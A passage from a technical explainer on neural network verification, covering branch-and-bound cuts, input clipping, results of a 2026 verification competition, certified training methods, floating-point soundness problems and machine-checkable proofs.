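When the indicators are whole numbers, the left side equals p only if every neuron matches the closed case, and is smaller otherwise, so the cut removes that pattern and no other. When the indicators are fractional, the cut can also raise the bound in cases that have not yet split any of these neurons.

Unlike the cuts described earlier, this one removes real runs of the network, all of which have already been proved safe. A bound computed with the cut therefore applies only to the remaining inputs. To get a bound for the whole box, the verifier must take the smaller of this bound and the closed case's bound.

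A cut becomes stronger if it involves fewer neurons. Suppose the search on the small network had split neuron 2 first and later closed the case with neuron 2 active and neuron 1 inactive. The cut is

d₂ − d₁ ≤ 0

and removes one of the four patterns. BICCOS gives each neuron on the path an influence score, drops neurons that seem to matter little, and checks whether the shorter combination still has a positive bound. Here the case with only neuron 1 inactive has a bound of 0.5, so neuron 2 was unnecessary. The cut becomes d₁ ≥ 1 and removes two patterns.

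BICCOS also looks for cuts before the main search by growing several shallow trees that start with different neurons. In the small network, a tree that splits neuron 1 gives d₁ ≥ 1, and one that splits neuron 2 gives d₂ ≥ 1. Together these cuts leave only the pattern in which both neurons are active, and its bound of 0.5 finishes the proof. This takes six bounds including the root, one more than the ordinary tree, but on large networks a cut that involves only a few neurons can help in thousands of cases. Zhou and colleagues report that a search can produce hundreds of useful cuts.

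### Clipping the input box

Splits also give information about the inputs. β-CROWN could use it to recompute l and u for every neuron in every case, but this is usually too slow, so implementations have kept the values from the root. Clip-and-Verify, by Zhou and colleagues, updates l and u with much less computation.

Suppose the search fixes a neuron as inactive, so z ≤ 0. Bound propagation has already produced a linear function of the input, a·x + c, that is never above z. Every input in the case must therefore satisfy a·x + c ≤ 0. Relaxed clipping shrinks the box to the smallest one that contains all the inputs satisfying this inequality. For a coordinate with aᵢ > 0, the new upper limit is

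xᵢ ≤ (−c − smallest value of the other terms aⱼxⱼ) / aᵢ

or the old limit if that is smaller. A coordinate with negative aᵢ gets a new lower limit in the same way. If a·x + c is positive everywhere in the box, the case is empty and the verifier discards it.

The condition that the property fails supplies another such inequality. At the root of the small network, CROWN's bound is f ≥ 0.5 − x₁, so a counterexample would need x₁ ≥ 0.5. Clipping the box to x₁ between 0.5 and 1 narrows both pre-activation ranges to [−0.5, 2]. The upper sides become h ≤ 0.8(z + 0.5), and

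h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.8(2x₁ + 1) ≤ 2.4

The new bound is 0.1, which proves the property without any branching.

After clipping, the verifier keeps the linear function for each neuron and finds its minimum and maximum over the smaller box, instead of running another backward pass. In one network with three hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, this took 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds to propagate the bounds again.

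A box only roughly describes a case with diagonal boundaries. When both neurons of the small network are active, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 together imply x₁ ≥ 0, but neither inequality shrinks the box by itself. Complete clipping, the multiplier method described earlier, keeps the inequalities, so it can find x₁ ≥ 0, but it needs a separate calculation for each neuron. With both forms of clipping available, Clip-and-Verify reduced the number of cases by up to 96%.

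### Tighter bounds or more cases

De Palma and colleagues measured how tighter but slower bounds affect the whole search on the same CIFAR-10 benchmark, always with BaBSR and a one-hour limit. The loose method solves the dual of the triangle relaxation. The tight one, called Active Set, also uses inequalities on a neuron's separate inputs, and its bounds improve with more iterations. In all but the first two rows, they used the tight method only where the search seemed hard.

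| Bounding method | Base: cases | Base: time | Wide: cases | Wide: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 68,582 | 827 s | 35,877 | 534 s |
| Tight everywhere, 100 iterations | 9,472 | 422 s | 1,873 | 170 s |
| Mixed, 100 iterations | 10,449 | 415 s | 2,402 | 163 s |
| Mixed, 600 iterations | 4,806 | 360 s | 1,404 | 181 s |
| Mixed, 1,650 iterations | 7,485 | 463 s | 1,635 | 286 s |

The first improvement in the bound easily justified the extra time it took. Going from 100 to 600 iterations helped on Base but not on Wide, and 1,650 iterations were slower on both. A low number of visited cases does not always indicate a tighter bound, because a slow method also visits fewer cases on problems that time out.

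The mixed rows use stratified bounding, which estimates whether a tighter bound would save more time than it takes. Let L be the parent's bound and g the average gain per split so far. If every path keeps gaining g, the cases close after −L/g more splits, and the subtree contains about

2^(−L/g + 1) − 1

cases. A tighter method that raises bounds by Δ leaves only −(L + Δ)/g splits. The verifier measures Δ once, at the root, and switches methods if the ratio of the two tree sizes exceeds the ratio of their times per case.

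For example, if L = −6, g = 1 and Δ = 2, the loose tree has 127 cases and the tight one has 31, so the tight method is worthwhile if it takes less than about four times as long per case. Tighter bounds help more when each split gains less. With g = 0.5, the trees have 8,191 and 511 cases, and the tight method is worthwhile even if it takes 16 times as long per case.

### Recognising a stalled search

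A small average gain per split is also a warning sign. With a bound of −6 and an average gain of 0.1, the formula predicts 60 more levels and over 10^18 cases. This is a rough estimate because it assumes steady gains and equally deep paths, but no plausible correction would make such a search finish. In the log, the number of open cases keeps growing while the worst bound hardly changes.

A flat overall bound is weaker evidence. In the small network, it stayed at −0.5 after the first split, though the proof was only one split away. The overall bound depends only on the worst case, so a search can close thousands of other cases first without changing it. A second measure is the share of the tree already closed. A leaf k splits deep counts for 1/2^k, and the shares of all the leaves add up to 1. In the small network, half the tree was closed after the first split. The remaining share can still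 require most of the work.

When the search stalls, the best response depends on the worst open cases. As at the root, the margins that an attack finds in these cases help to show whether the search needs a nearly exact method or only cuts and better values of l and u. If one child of each split closes while the other keeps its parent's bound, the branching rule may be choosing neurons that matter little. A rule that looks further ahead is then worth trying, but no branching rule would help in Jeroslow's parity example.

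## How much gets decided in practice, and how training changes it

The best verifier in the 2026 competition decided about 94% of the problems in the main track. This share depends partly on the choice of problems and would be much lower on networks that weren't trained for verification. Branch and bound proved the property for 1.2% of images on one adversarially trained image classifier, compared with 64.4% on a network with the same architecture that was trained for verification.

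### The 2026 competition

The main track had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit chosen by whoever proposed the benchmark. For example, the limit was 20 seconds for a chatbot query and 100 seconds for a CIFAR-100 image. According to Ladner and colleagues, the rules cap the total time for a benchmark at six hours, although two benchmarks had more. The tools ran on cloud machines of equal cost, and each team chose whether to use one with a GPU.

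The organisers rescaled the points on each benchmark to give the best tool 100, so a benchmark with 12 problems counts as much as one with 1,080.

α,β-CROWN won with 3,164 problems decided, of which 1,982 were proofs and 1,182 were counterexamples. That leaves 209 problems, or 6.2%, including one for which the organisers rejected its answer. It had the best or joint best score on 21 of the 24 benchmarks.

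Vibecheck came second, deciding 3,108 problems (92.1%) with no rejected answers. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It combines known techniques with a GPU branch-and-bound solver that they describe as "maybe new".

The overall share of problems decided is a poor measure of progress from year to year, because the problems change. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that α,β-CROWN also won that year's main track, which had only 16 benchmarks. The share also depends on how many problems each benchmark contributes. α,β-CROWN decided every problem in the chatbot benchmark, which makes up almost a third of the 2026 problems. Without that benchmark, α,β-CROWN's share falls from 93.8% to 90.9%.

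### Where the undecided problems are

α,β-CROWN decided every problem in 13 benchmarks. Five of the others account for 190 of the 209 problems it left undecided. The table shows these five and some others for comparison. The last column gives the proofs by SuperSimple, the minimal verifier that never branches.

| Benchmark | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Proved by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
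| Vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 | no result |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 | 0 |
| CORA (image classifiers) | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 | 21 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 | 0 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 54 |
| Chatbot queries | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 | 161 |
| Malware classifiers | 150 | 121 | 29 | 0 | 120 |
| Database and streaming systems | 194 | 194 | 0 | 0 | 26 |

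All five hard benchmarks consist of image classifiers. Time limits explain some of the difficulty. The CORA benchmark, for instance, tests speed and allows about 30 seconds per problem.

On the vision transformer benchmark, a lower-ranked tool, ACT, answered "unsat" on all 200 problems, and the organisers counted every answer as correct. But the benchmark excludes images for which PGD found a counterexample, so it may not reveal unsound verifiers, as its proposers warn. Until another tool confirms ACT's answers, 123 is the safer count of properties proved.

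### How many properties the root bound proves

SuperSimple gives the most direct estimate of how often a bound is enough without branching. It proved 544 properties on the 16 benchmarks with results for both it and the winner, α,β-CROWN. α,β-CROWN proved 1,607, so about a third of its proofs needed no branching.

The share could be higher or lower on another set of problems. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the proposers removed images that plain CROWN could verify, and they chose most of the certified training problems for their long running times. SuperSimple proved nothing on these three benchmarks, and its share rises to 41% without them. It also ran on a machine without a GPU, so it may have run out of time on problems that the same bounds could have proved.

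The variation between benchmarks is more informative than the average. On the malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and branching added one more. On the database and streaming systems, SuperSimple proved only 26 and branching added 168. Such a difference need not come from the function the network computes, as the Relusplitter benchmark shows. Relusplitter rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable while every output stays the same. On this benchmark, which also includes some of the original networks, SuperSimple proved 28 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 96.

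### Training on a bound

If the bound depends so much on the network, one option is to train the network so that its bound is positive. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the true class's score is low compared with its rivals'. With two classes and a margin m, the usual loss is

loss = log(1 + e^(−m))

To make a network robust, training should lower the worst loss over the box around each training image. The loss falls as the margin rises, so finding the worst loss means finding the smallest margin, which is the verification problem. Training needs millions of these losses, so it has to use estimates.

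Adversarial training computes its loss from the margin that PGD finds, which is never below the true minimum, so the loss never exceeds the true worst-case loss. Certified training uses a lower bound on the margin, so its loss is never below the true worst-case loss. The small network with f = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂ shows how far apart these estimates can be.

| Margin used in the loss | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|
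| At the centre of the box | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| Found by PGD, equal to the true minimum | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Root relaxation | −0.5 | 0.97 |
| Interval bound | −1.5 | 1.70 |

Training on the interval bound lowers the last of these losses, for example by shrinking the weights. If both hidden neurons have weight −0.5 in f instead of −1, the interval bound rises from −1.5 to 0.5, and interval arithmetic alone proves the property.

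The drawback is that f now varies only between 1.5 and 2.5 over the box, instead of between 0.5 and 2.5. A flatter network is easier to verify but less able to separate similar inputs from different classes, which is one way certified training can reduce ordinary accuracy.

Interval training starts with a tiny box and enlarges it gradually, because training on the full box from the start is unstable. The first version of the method needed hundreds of passes through the data for this stage. Later work shortened the stage with better starting weights and an extra penalty term.

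### Why looser bounds can train better networks

In experiments, training with imprecise interval bounds has consistently outperformed training with more precise ones, as Mao, Müller and colleagues note in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*. This is surprising because a tighter bound gives a better estimate of the worst loss.

De Palma attributes this to the smoothness and continuity of the interval bound. Training follows gradients, so it works best when a small change in the weights causes a small change in the loss. A neuron with one input x in [−1, 1] shows how a tighter method can violate this:

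f = c + ReLU(x + b)

CROWN's usual rule replaces the ReLU with a line of slope 0 if b is just below zero and slope 1 if b is just above. The first choice gives a lower bound of c, and the second gives about c − 1. A tiny change in b can therefore move the bound by almost 1, and the gradient on either side does not reflect this jump. The interval bound is c in both cases. α-CROWN could avoid the jump by tuning the slope, but that would add several passes to every training step.

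CROWN-IBP is a compromise that uses interval bounds for the hidden layers and CROWN for the output. In its original form, it shifts towards pure interval bounds as the box grows. Researchers are also trying to smooth the loss so that tighter relaxations are easier to train with. Baader and colleagues' results on the triangle relaxation suggest that tighter relaxations allow more expressive networks in principle. The finding that intervals work best therefore applies to current training methods and may not hold for later ones.

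### Mixing attacks with bounds

Pure interval training produces networks that are easy to verify but not very accurate. The best current methods combine the interval bound with an attack. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses:

α × (loss from the interval bound) + (1 − α) × (loss from the attack)

Here α is between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the slopes in α-CROWN. Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training, and α = 1 gives interval training. For the small network, α = 0.5 gives a loss of 1.09.

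Two related methods combine the attack and the interval bound before computing the loss. CC-IBP averages the two margins. With α = 0.5, the margins of 0.5 and −1.5 average to −0.5, and the loss is 0.97. SABR computes an interval bound for a smaller box that contains the input found by the attack. If PGD ends at (1, 0) and the small box has half the original radius, x₁ ranges from 0 to 1 and x₂ from −0.5 to 0.5. The interval bound for this box is also −0.5. It is not a valid bound for the full box, but training does not need one because the proof comes from verification after training.

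De Palma calls such losses expressive because adjusting one parameter, α, moves them continuously from the attack's loss to the bound's loss. A small α keeps more of the accuracy of adversarial training but makes the network harder to verify.

### Why networks trained for verification still time out

The Challenging Certified Training benchmark came out of a study by Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University. Kaulen trained six convolutional networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 (4.99%) timed out. These timeouts alone add up to about 35 days of computing.

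| Data and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

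The mixed loss helps explain the timeouts. Suppose that on some image the attack finds a margin of 3 and the interval bound is −3. Pure interval training gives a loss of 3.05, which puts strong pressure on the network to raise the bound. MTL-IBP with α = 0.05 gives a loss of only 0.20, so the pressure is much weaker. The bound can stay negative. A verifier must then close the gap with tighter relaxations and branching, and the search times out when the gap is too large.

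The larger radius has fewer timeouts, perhaps because wide boxes make interval bounds so loose that training has to weight them more heavily. The networks are then easier to verify but much less accurate. At 8/255, a perfect verifier could raise the narrower network's certified accuracy by at most 1.34 points, to 36.83%. For nearly all the other images, the network either misclassifies the original or has a known counterexample, so better training would help far more than better verification.

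Kaulen selected ten images per network for the competition. Earlier runs had decided two of them in under 10 seconds, two in 10 to 100 seconds, and three in 100 to 1,000 seconds, and had timed out on the other three. With an average time limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN decided 38 of the 60 problems and Vibecheck decided 33.

### What verifiability costs in accuracy

De Palma compared adversarially trained networks with networks of the same architecture trained with a version of CC-IBP. The table gives results on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack measures resistance to attacks across the full test set, and branch and bound ran for up to 600 seconds on each of the first 500 images.

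| Radius | Training | Standard accuracy | Withstood AutoAttack | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | Certified | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | Adversarial | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | Certified | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |

At the smaller radius, certified training lowers standard accuracy by about seven points and raises the proved share from almost nothing to nearly two thirds. At the larger radius, it lowers standard accuracy by 23 points. The adversarially trained networks withstand more attacks at both radii, so they may well be more robust, but hardly any of that robustness can be proved. Tighter relaxations and GPU branching have therefore not removed the problem that Salman and colleagues found in 2019.

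De Palma's method, CC-Dist, uses the adversarially trained network as a teacher. The new network is trained to keep its bounds positive, while an extra loss term pulls the values in its last hidden layer towards the teacher's. At a radius of 2/255, this raised average standard accuracy from plain CC-IBP's 79.83% to 81.59%, and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, only standard accuracy clearly improved. On ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with a radius of 1/255, CC-Dist reached 28.62% standard accuracy and 14.12% certified accuracy, so certified training remains far from practical accuracy on harder image datasets.

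Small improvements like these are hard to interpret because results depend on how carefully researchers tune each method. The 2025 benchmark *CTBench* found that the advantage claimed for recent methods shrinks significantly when older methods get the same training schedule and well-chosen settings.

In their comparison of certified training methods, Kaulen and colleagues object to judging a method by a single network. Changing α trades standard accuracy for certified accuracy, so one method may look better only because its developers preferred a different balance. They search automatically for each method's Pareto front, the set of results where neither accuracy can rise without the other falling. Complete verification of every candidate network would take too long, so the search estimates certified accuracy with a fast incomplete verifier.

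The search often found better settings than the original papers used. It also showed that progress in recent years was smaller than claimed, especially at larger radii. No method was best in every case. SABR generally did better where standard accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees.

Kaulen's competition networks support the point about tuning. The narrower CIFAR-10 network for 2/255 has higher standard and certified accuracy than the CC-Dist average, even though it was trained with MTL-IBP, an older method that uses no teacher. The longer time limit may explain part of the difference in certified accuracy, but it does not affect standard accuracy. On TinyImageNet, CC-Dist has higher standard accuracy but slightly lower certified accuracy.

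### Matching the verifier to the training

A network trained against one relaxation may be hard to verify with another. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) reports this for a digit classifier trained against a semidefinite relaxation. A verifier based on linear programming proved 14% of the images robust, and one based on a different semidefinite relaxation proved 22%. Running the second verifier only on the images that the first left undecided brought the combined total to 36%. Attacks showed that no verifier could exceed 48%.

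The semidefinite method alone should in principle have been enough, but its solver often failed to converge. It also took 156 minutes, while the combination took 72.

### The largest networks and the range of properties

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the competition's main track was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, which cover changes to anything from a single pixel to every pixel. The vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 problems undecided. A small change to an image may leave most of a large network's neurons stable, while a small network can have many unstable ones.

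Transformers also contain operations that are harder to relax than a ReLU. Their attention layers multiply pairs of values that each depend on the input, then apply exponentials to the results, so a verifier needs linear bounds for those operations too. The competition's transformers are deliberately simple, with two or three layers and three attention heads. The 123 proofs show that the predicted class of a CIFAR-10 image stays the same when each colour value changes by up to 1/255, but the networks classify only around 60% of unmodified images correctly.

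Many of the other properties concern physical systems. For a network that controls a simulated quadrotor, α,β-CROWN decided all 80 problems about whether the controller is stable, proving 68 of them. It also decided 68 of 69 problems on power grids, where the network includes sines and cosines. For a simplified object detector, it proved in 66 of 72 cases that at least one predicted box still identifies the right object after the image changes. For traffic sign classifiers with weights limited to −1 and 1, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of 45 problems, and no tool proved any of the properties.

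An additional track had 245 problems, some of which need the new query language, VNN-LIB 2.0. α,β-CROWN's answers to all of them counted as correct, with 91 proofs and 154 counterexamples.

Work on verifying language models is at an early stage. Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen published *ZonoGPT: Towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models* in September 2026. An abstract domain is a family of shapes, such as zonotopes, that a verifier uses to enclose the values a network can reach. Duong and Nguyen also develop NeuralSAT.

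The main track of the competition contained no language models. The chatbot benchmark comes closest, but the verifier checks only a small classifier with 128 hidden neurons, not the language model that produces the classifier's inputs. In 662 of the 1,080 boxes of input vectors, the classifier gives the wrong answer for at least one vector, although that vector may not correspond to any sentence a user could type.

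## Checking a positive bound: rounding, software errors and proofs a machine can check

A verifier that reports a lower bound of 0.000001 may not have proved the property. The theory behind the bound assumes exact real arithmetic, but the program uses floating point, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after every operation. The deployed network also rounds, and it often performs the operations in a different order. Bugs in the verifier can cause larger errors. One safeguard is to have the verifier write out its proof so that a separate, much simpler program can check it.

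### How rounding can turn a negative bound positive

Single precision, the 32-bit format that neural networks commonly use, keeps about seven significant digits. Suppose a verifier computes a bound by starting from 1, subtracting 0.00000002 for each of 100 neurons, and then subtracting 0.999999. The exact result is

1 − 100 × 0.00000002 − 0.999999 = −0.000001

In single precision, the largest number below 1 is about 0.99999994. The first subtraction should give 0.99999998, but the program rounds this to 1 because it is closer to 1 than to 0.99999994. The same happens with the other 99 small terms. The final result is about +0.000001, so the verifier reports a proof. If it had added up the 100 small terms first, it would have subtracted 0.000002 in one step and obtained about −0.000001.

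In 64-bit arithmetic, either order gives the right sign. α,β-CROWN can run in 32 or 64 bits, so a bound close to zero is easy to recheck in 64 bits. The recheck is not a proof, because 64-bit arithmetic also rounds, and it does not cover the errors of a deployed network that runs in 32 bits.

### Counterexamples to networks reported as verified

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that an attacker can exploit floating-point errors. They used MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, on small image classifiers.

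They started with an image that MIPVerify had reported as robust and darkened it until MIPVerify's answer was about to change. MIPVerify still reported the darkened image as robust, but the smallest margin in its box was barely above zero. They then used MIPVerify to find an input in the box with nearly the smallest margin, and changed that input's pixels at random, by at most 0.0000002 at a time, until rounding errors pushed the computed margin below zero.

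They tried this on 32 images from each of two datasets, using five implementations of convolution in the library PyTorch. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a misclassified image inside the supposedly safe box. Each implementation failed at least seven times. Winograd convolution, which is faster but rounds less accurately, accounted for 32 of the 82. In the hardest successful case, the network computed a margin of 0.00032 at the starting input, and tiny changes still brought it below zero. The researchers had moved each image to the edge of what the verifier would accept, so these figures do not measure how often ordinary verified images fail.

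CROWN was harder to exploit because its relaxation gap was larger than the darkened images' tiny margins. It verified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the darkened ones. But Jia and Rinard also built a network that defeated it. They set one neuron's bias so that its largest pre-activation was zero in exact arithmetic, so the neuron should never become active. Rounding in the running network made it slightly active, which was enough to change the predicted class. This is a risk for anyone who relies on a verifier's report when accepting networks from strangers.

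No fixed safety allowance, such as verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, is enough for every network. In the constructed example, the network multiplies its outputs by 10⁷ and clips them to the range from −2 to 2, which makes the rounding errors as large as ordinary scores.

### Rounding in the safe direction

A verifier can instead round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which is known as outward or directed rounding. In the example with 100 neurons, the first subtraction then gives 0.99999994 instead of 1, and the final bound is about −0.000005. This is looser than the exact −0.000001, but it is valid.

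Some incomplete verifiers already worked this way in 2020. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, uses related methods. Its developers claim floating-point soundness only for CPU runs, though it can also use a GPU.

Outward rounding in the verifier must also cover the deployed network's rounding errors, which depend on how the network runs. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend that developers state which implementations their proofs apply to. Using exact fractions would remove the verifier's own rounding errors, but solving mixed-integer programs this way is slow, and the result applies only to a network that also computes exactly.

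Another option is to quantise the network, which means restricting its numbers to fixed steps. If all activations and weights are multiples of 1/16, every exact product or sum of products is a multiple of 1/256, or about 0.004. A computed sum that is wrong by 0.001 is still closest to the right multiple, so rounding to the nearest multiple removes the error.

### Errors in the 2026 competition

Eight of the 13 tools in the main track gave at least one incorrect result or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues count both kinds of error together.

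| Tool | Errors | Correct answers | Where the errors occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 | 661 on chatbot queries, the rest on 16 other benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 | 86 on chatbot queries, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 | 54 on chatbot queries, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 | 7 on distribution shifts, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 | image generation |
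| CORA | 1 | 1,776 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 | SoundnessBench |

Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that processes them, so its error total is little evidence about false proofs. For the other tools, the combined count does not separate false proofs from other errors. False proofs are more dangerous because a user cannot detect them by running the network once.

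Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright and n2v had no known errors, but they may still have produced false proofs, which can go unnoticed unless the right answer is known in advance.

The SAT ReLU benchmark provides verification problems with known answers. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable logical formulas, then encoded each as a network. The property to be verified for each network is false exactly when its formula is satisfiable.

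ACT also tests its bounds by running the network on sample inputs and checking that the values stay within them. A value outside its bounds proves that the verifier has a bug, although ACT's ten errors show that this test does not catch every bug.

### A stricter rule for counterexamples

Rounding also complicates the checking of counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample that violated the query's constraints by no more than a fixed tolerance. To see the problem, change the constant in the small network:

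f = 2.00005 − h₁ − h₂

The true minimum over the box is 0.00005, so the property holds. If x₁ were 1.0001, just outside the box, the margin would be −0.00015. A judge who allowed an error of 0.0001 in the inputs would accept this point as a counterexample, even though a verifier could correctly prove the property.

In 2026 the organisers allowed no tolerance on the inputs. They ran each submitted input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and checked the output against the original query. If the output satisfied the query exactly, the counterexample counted in full, and any tool that had answered "unsat" lost points.

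If the output missed by at most 0.0001, the tool still received full points, since its own arithmetic might have given a slightly different result, but the organisers did not use that counterexample to penalise other tools. In the example above, the input (1, 1) has a margin of 0.00005, so both "sat" and "unsat" could earn points. The rule prevents a counterexample that only nearly works from counting against a correct proof, but it does not settle every borderline case. Ladner and colleagues note that the reference run also rounds, so a different implementation could still change the result very close to zero.

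### Planted counterexamples

SoundnessBench, by Zhou and colleagues, tests directly for false proofs by giving verifiers problems with planted counterexamples. A verifier that returns "unsat" on such a problem, meaning that no counterexample exists, is wrong. The counterexamples are hard to find because otherwise the verifier's attack would settle the problem before the code that computes bounds ran. The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou.

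The 2026 competition used a version with 60 problems on two networks, some with planted counterexamples and others without.

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |

The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark, and their tool made its only main-track error on it. PyRAT and CORA found few or no counterexamples, but they left those problems undecided instead of claiming a proof. Such a benchmark can reveal only the bugs that its networks trigger, so a clean result is weak evidence that a tool is correct on networks with other types of layer.

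### Certifying one case with multipliers

A counterexample is easy to check, even if it took a long time to find. A proof has to establish the bound for every input in the box, so checking it may involve very many cases. If every true property had a short proof, NP would equal coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. Most complexity theorists doubt that the two classes are equal.

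The multipliers of a Lagrangian dual provide a proof for one case. Take the small network with f = 3.2 − h₁ − h₂ and suppose the verifier reports a multiplier of t = 0.5. The checker puts t into the dual formula:

g = 3.2 + 2·min(−2t, 0, 2t − 2) − 2t

In exact fractions, the bound is 16/5 − 2 − 1 = 1/5, which is positive, so the property holds. The check does not depend on how the verifier found t.

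Rounding errors in the multiplier do not invalidate the bound, because by weak duality every admissible multiplier gives a valid bound. If the verifier returns t = 0.4999999, the checker gets 0.1999998, which is also positive. Every floating-point number is an exact fraction, so the checker can use the verifier's multipliers as they are. If the exact bound is zero or negative, the checker rejects the certificate and the property is undecided again.

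The formula also uses l = −2 and u = 2, so the checker must confirm those bounds. In the first layer it can recompute them with interval arithmetic, but tighter bounds in later layers need their own multipliers. The checker must also confirm that every multiplier on an inequality has the right sign.

Exact arithmetic is slow, but the checker evaluates the dual only once for each case, whereas the verifier may have taken hundreds of steps to find the multipliers. A checker can instead use outward rounding, which is faster and still safe.

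### Certifying the whole tree

If the verifier branched, the proof is a tree with a certificate at each leaf. For the small network with f = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂, the tree found earlier has three leaves. The multipliers at each leaf give a linear lower bound on the margin, which the checker minimises over the box.

| Leaf | Lower bound on f | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 inactive | 1.5 − (x₁ − x₂)/2 | 0.5 |
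| Neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive | 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 |
| Both active | 2.5 − 2x₁ | 0.5 |

The checker must also confirm that the leaves cover the whole box, which they do if every split has both an active and an inactive branch. If the last row were missing, every listed bound would still be positive, but the proof would not cover inputs that make both neurons active.

At these leaves, the multipliers for the split constraints are all zero. In the variant used earlier to introduce β-CROWN, f = 2.5 + h₁ − h₂, the case with neuron 1 active needs a positive β, so the certificate must include that β. If the verifier used cuts, the proof must justify them too.

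With this arrangement, users no longer have to trust the verifier. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that it is enough to verify the checker, which is a much simpler program.

### Verifiers that produce proofs

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added proofs of this kind to Marabou. Their proofs work by contradiction. Each leaf assumes that a counterexample exists and gives a list of multipliers that combine the network's equations into an impossible one. In their worked example, x₁ is at least 2 and x₂ is at most 1. At one leaf, the multipliers produce the equation

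b = −2x₁ + 2x₂

where b is a pre-activation. It can be at most −2, but the leaf requires b to be zero or more, so the leaf contains no counterexample. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a linear system has no solution.

On ACAS Xu, producing the proofs added an average of 5.7% to verification time, and checking them was usually much faster than the original verification. The method covers ReLU and other piecewise linear functions but not sigmoid or tanh.

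Marabou's first proof checker was written in C++ and used floating point, so it could make rounding errors. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rebuilt it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, so that they could prove the checker itself correct (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, 2024). An earlier version of the Imandra checker, described in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), lets users trade reliability for speed, for example by accepting parts of a proof without checking them.

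Proof size is a serious obstacle. Storing one 8-byte multiplier per neuron at each leaf takes about 7 megabytes for a tree with 230 leaves and a network of 3,920 neurons. But if the verifier tightens l and u throughout the network, each new bound may need its own multipliers for all earlier neurons. That can add about 15 million numbers, or over 120 megabytes, for a single set of bounds.

Verifiers tend to record every such intermediate result, even those the final proof doesn't use. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents algorithms that remove the unnecessary ones. The best of them made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average and reduced checking time by 30% to 88%.

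In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose shortening proofs by replacing the network with a simpler, abstract one. One part of the proof shows that the property holds for the abstract network, and another shows that the result carries over to the original. Verifiers currently have to turn off some optimisations to produce proofs, and this method would let them use abstraction while doing so. They describe the method as work in progress.

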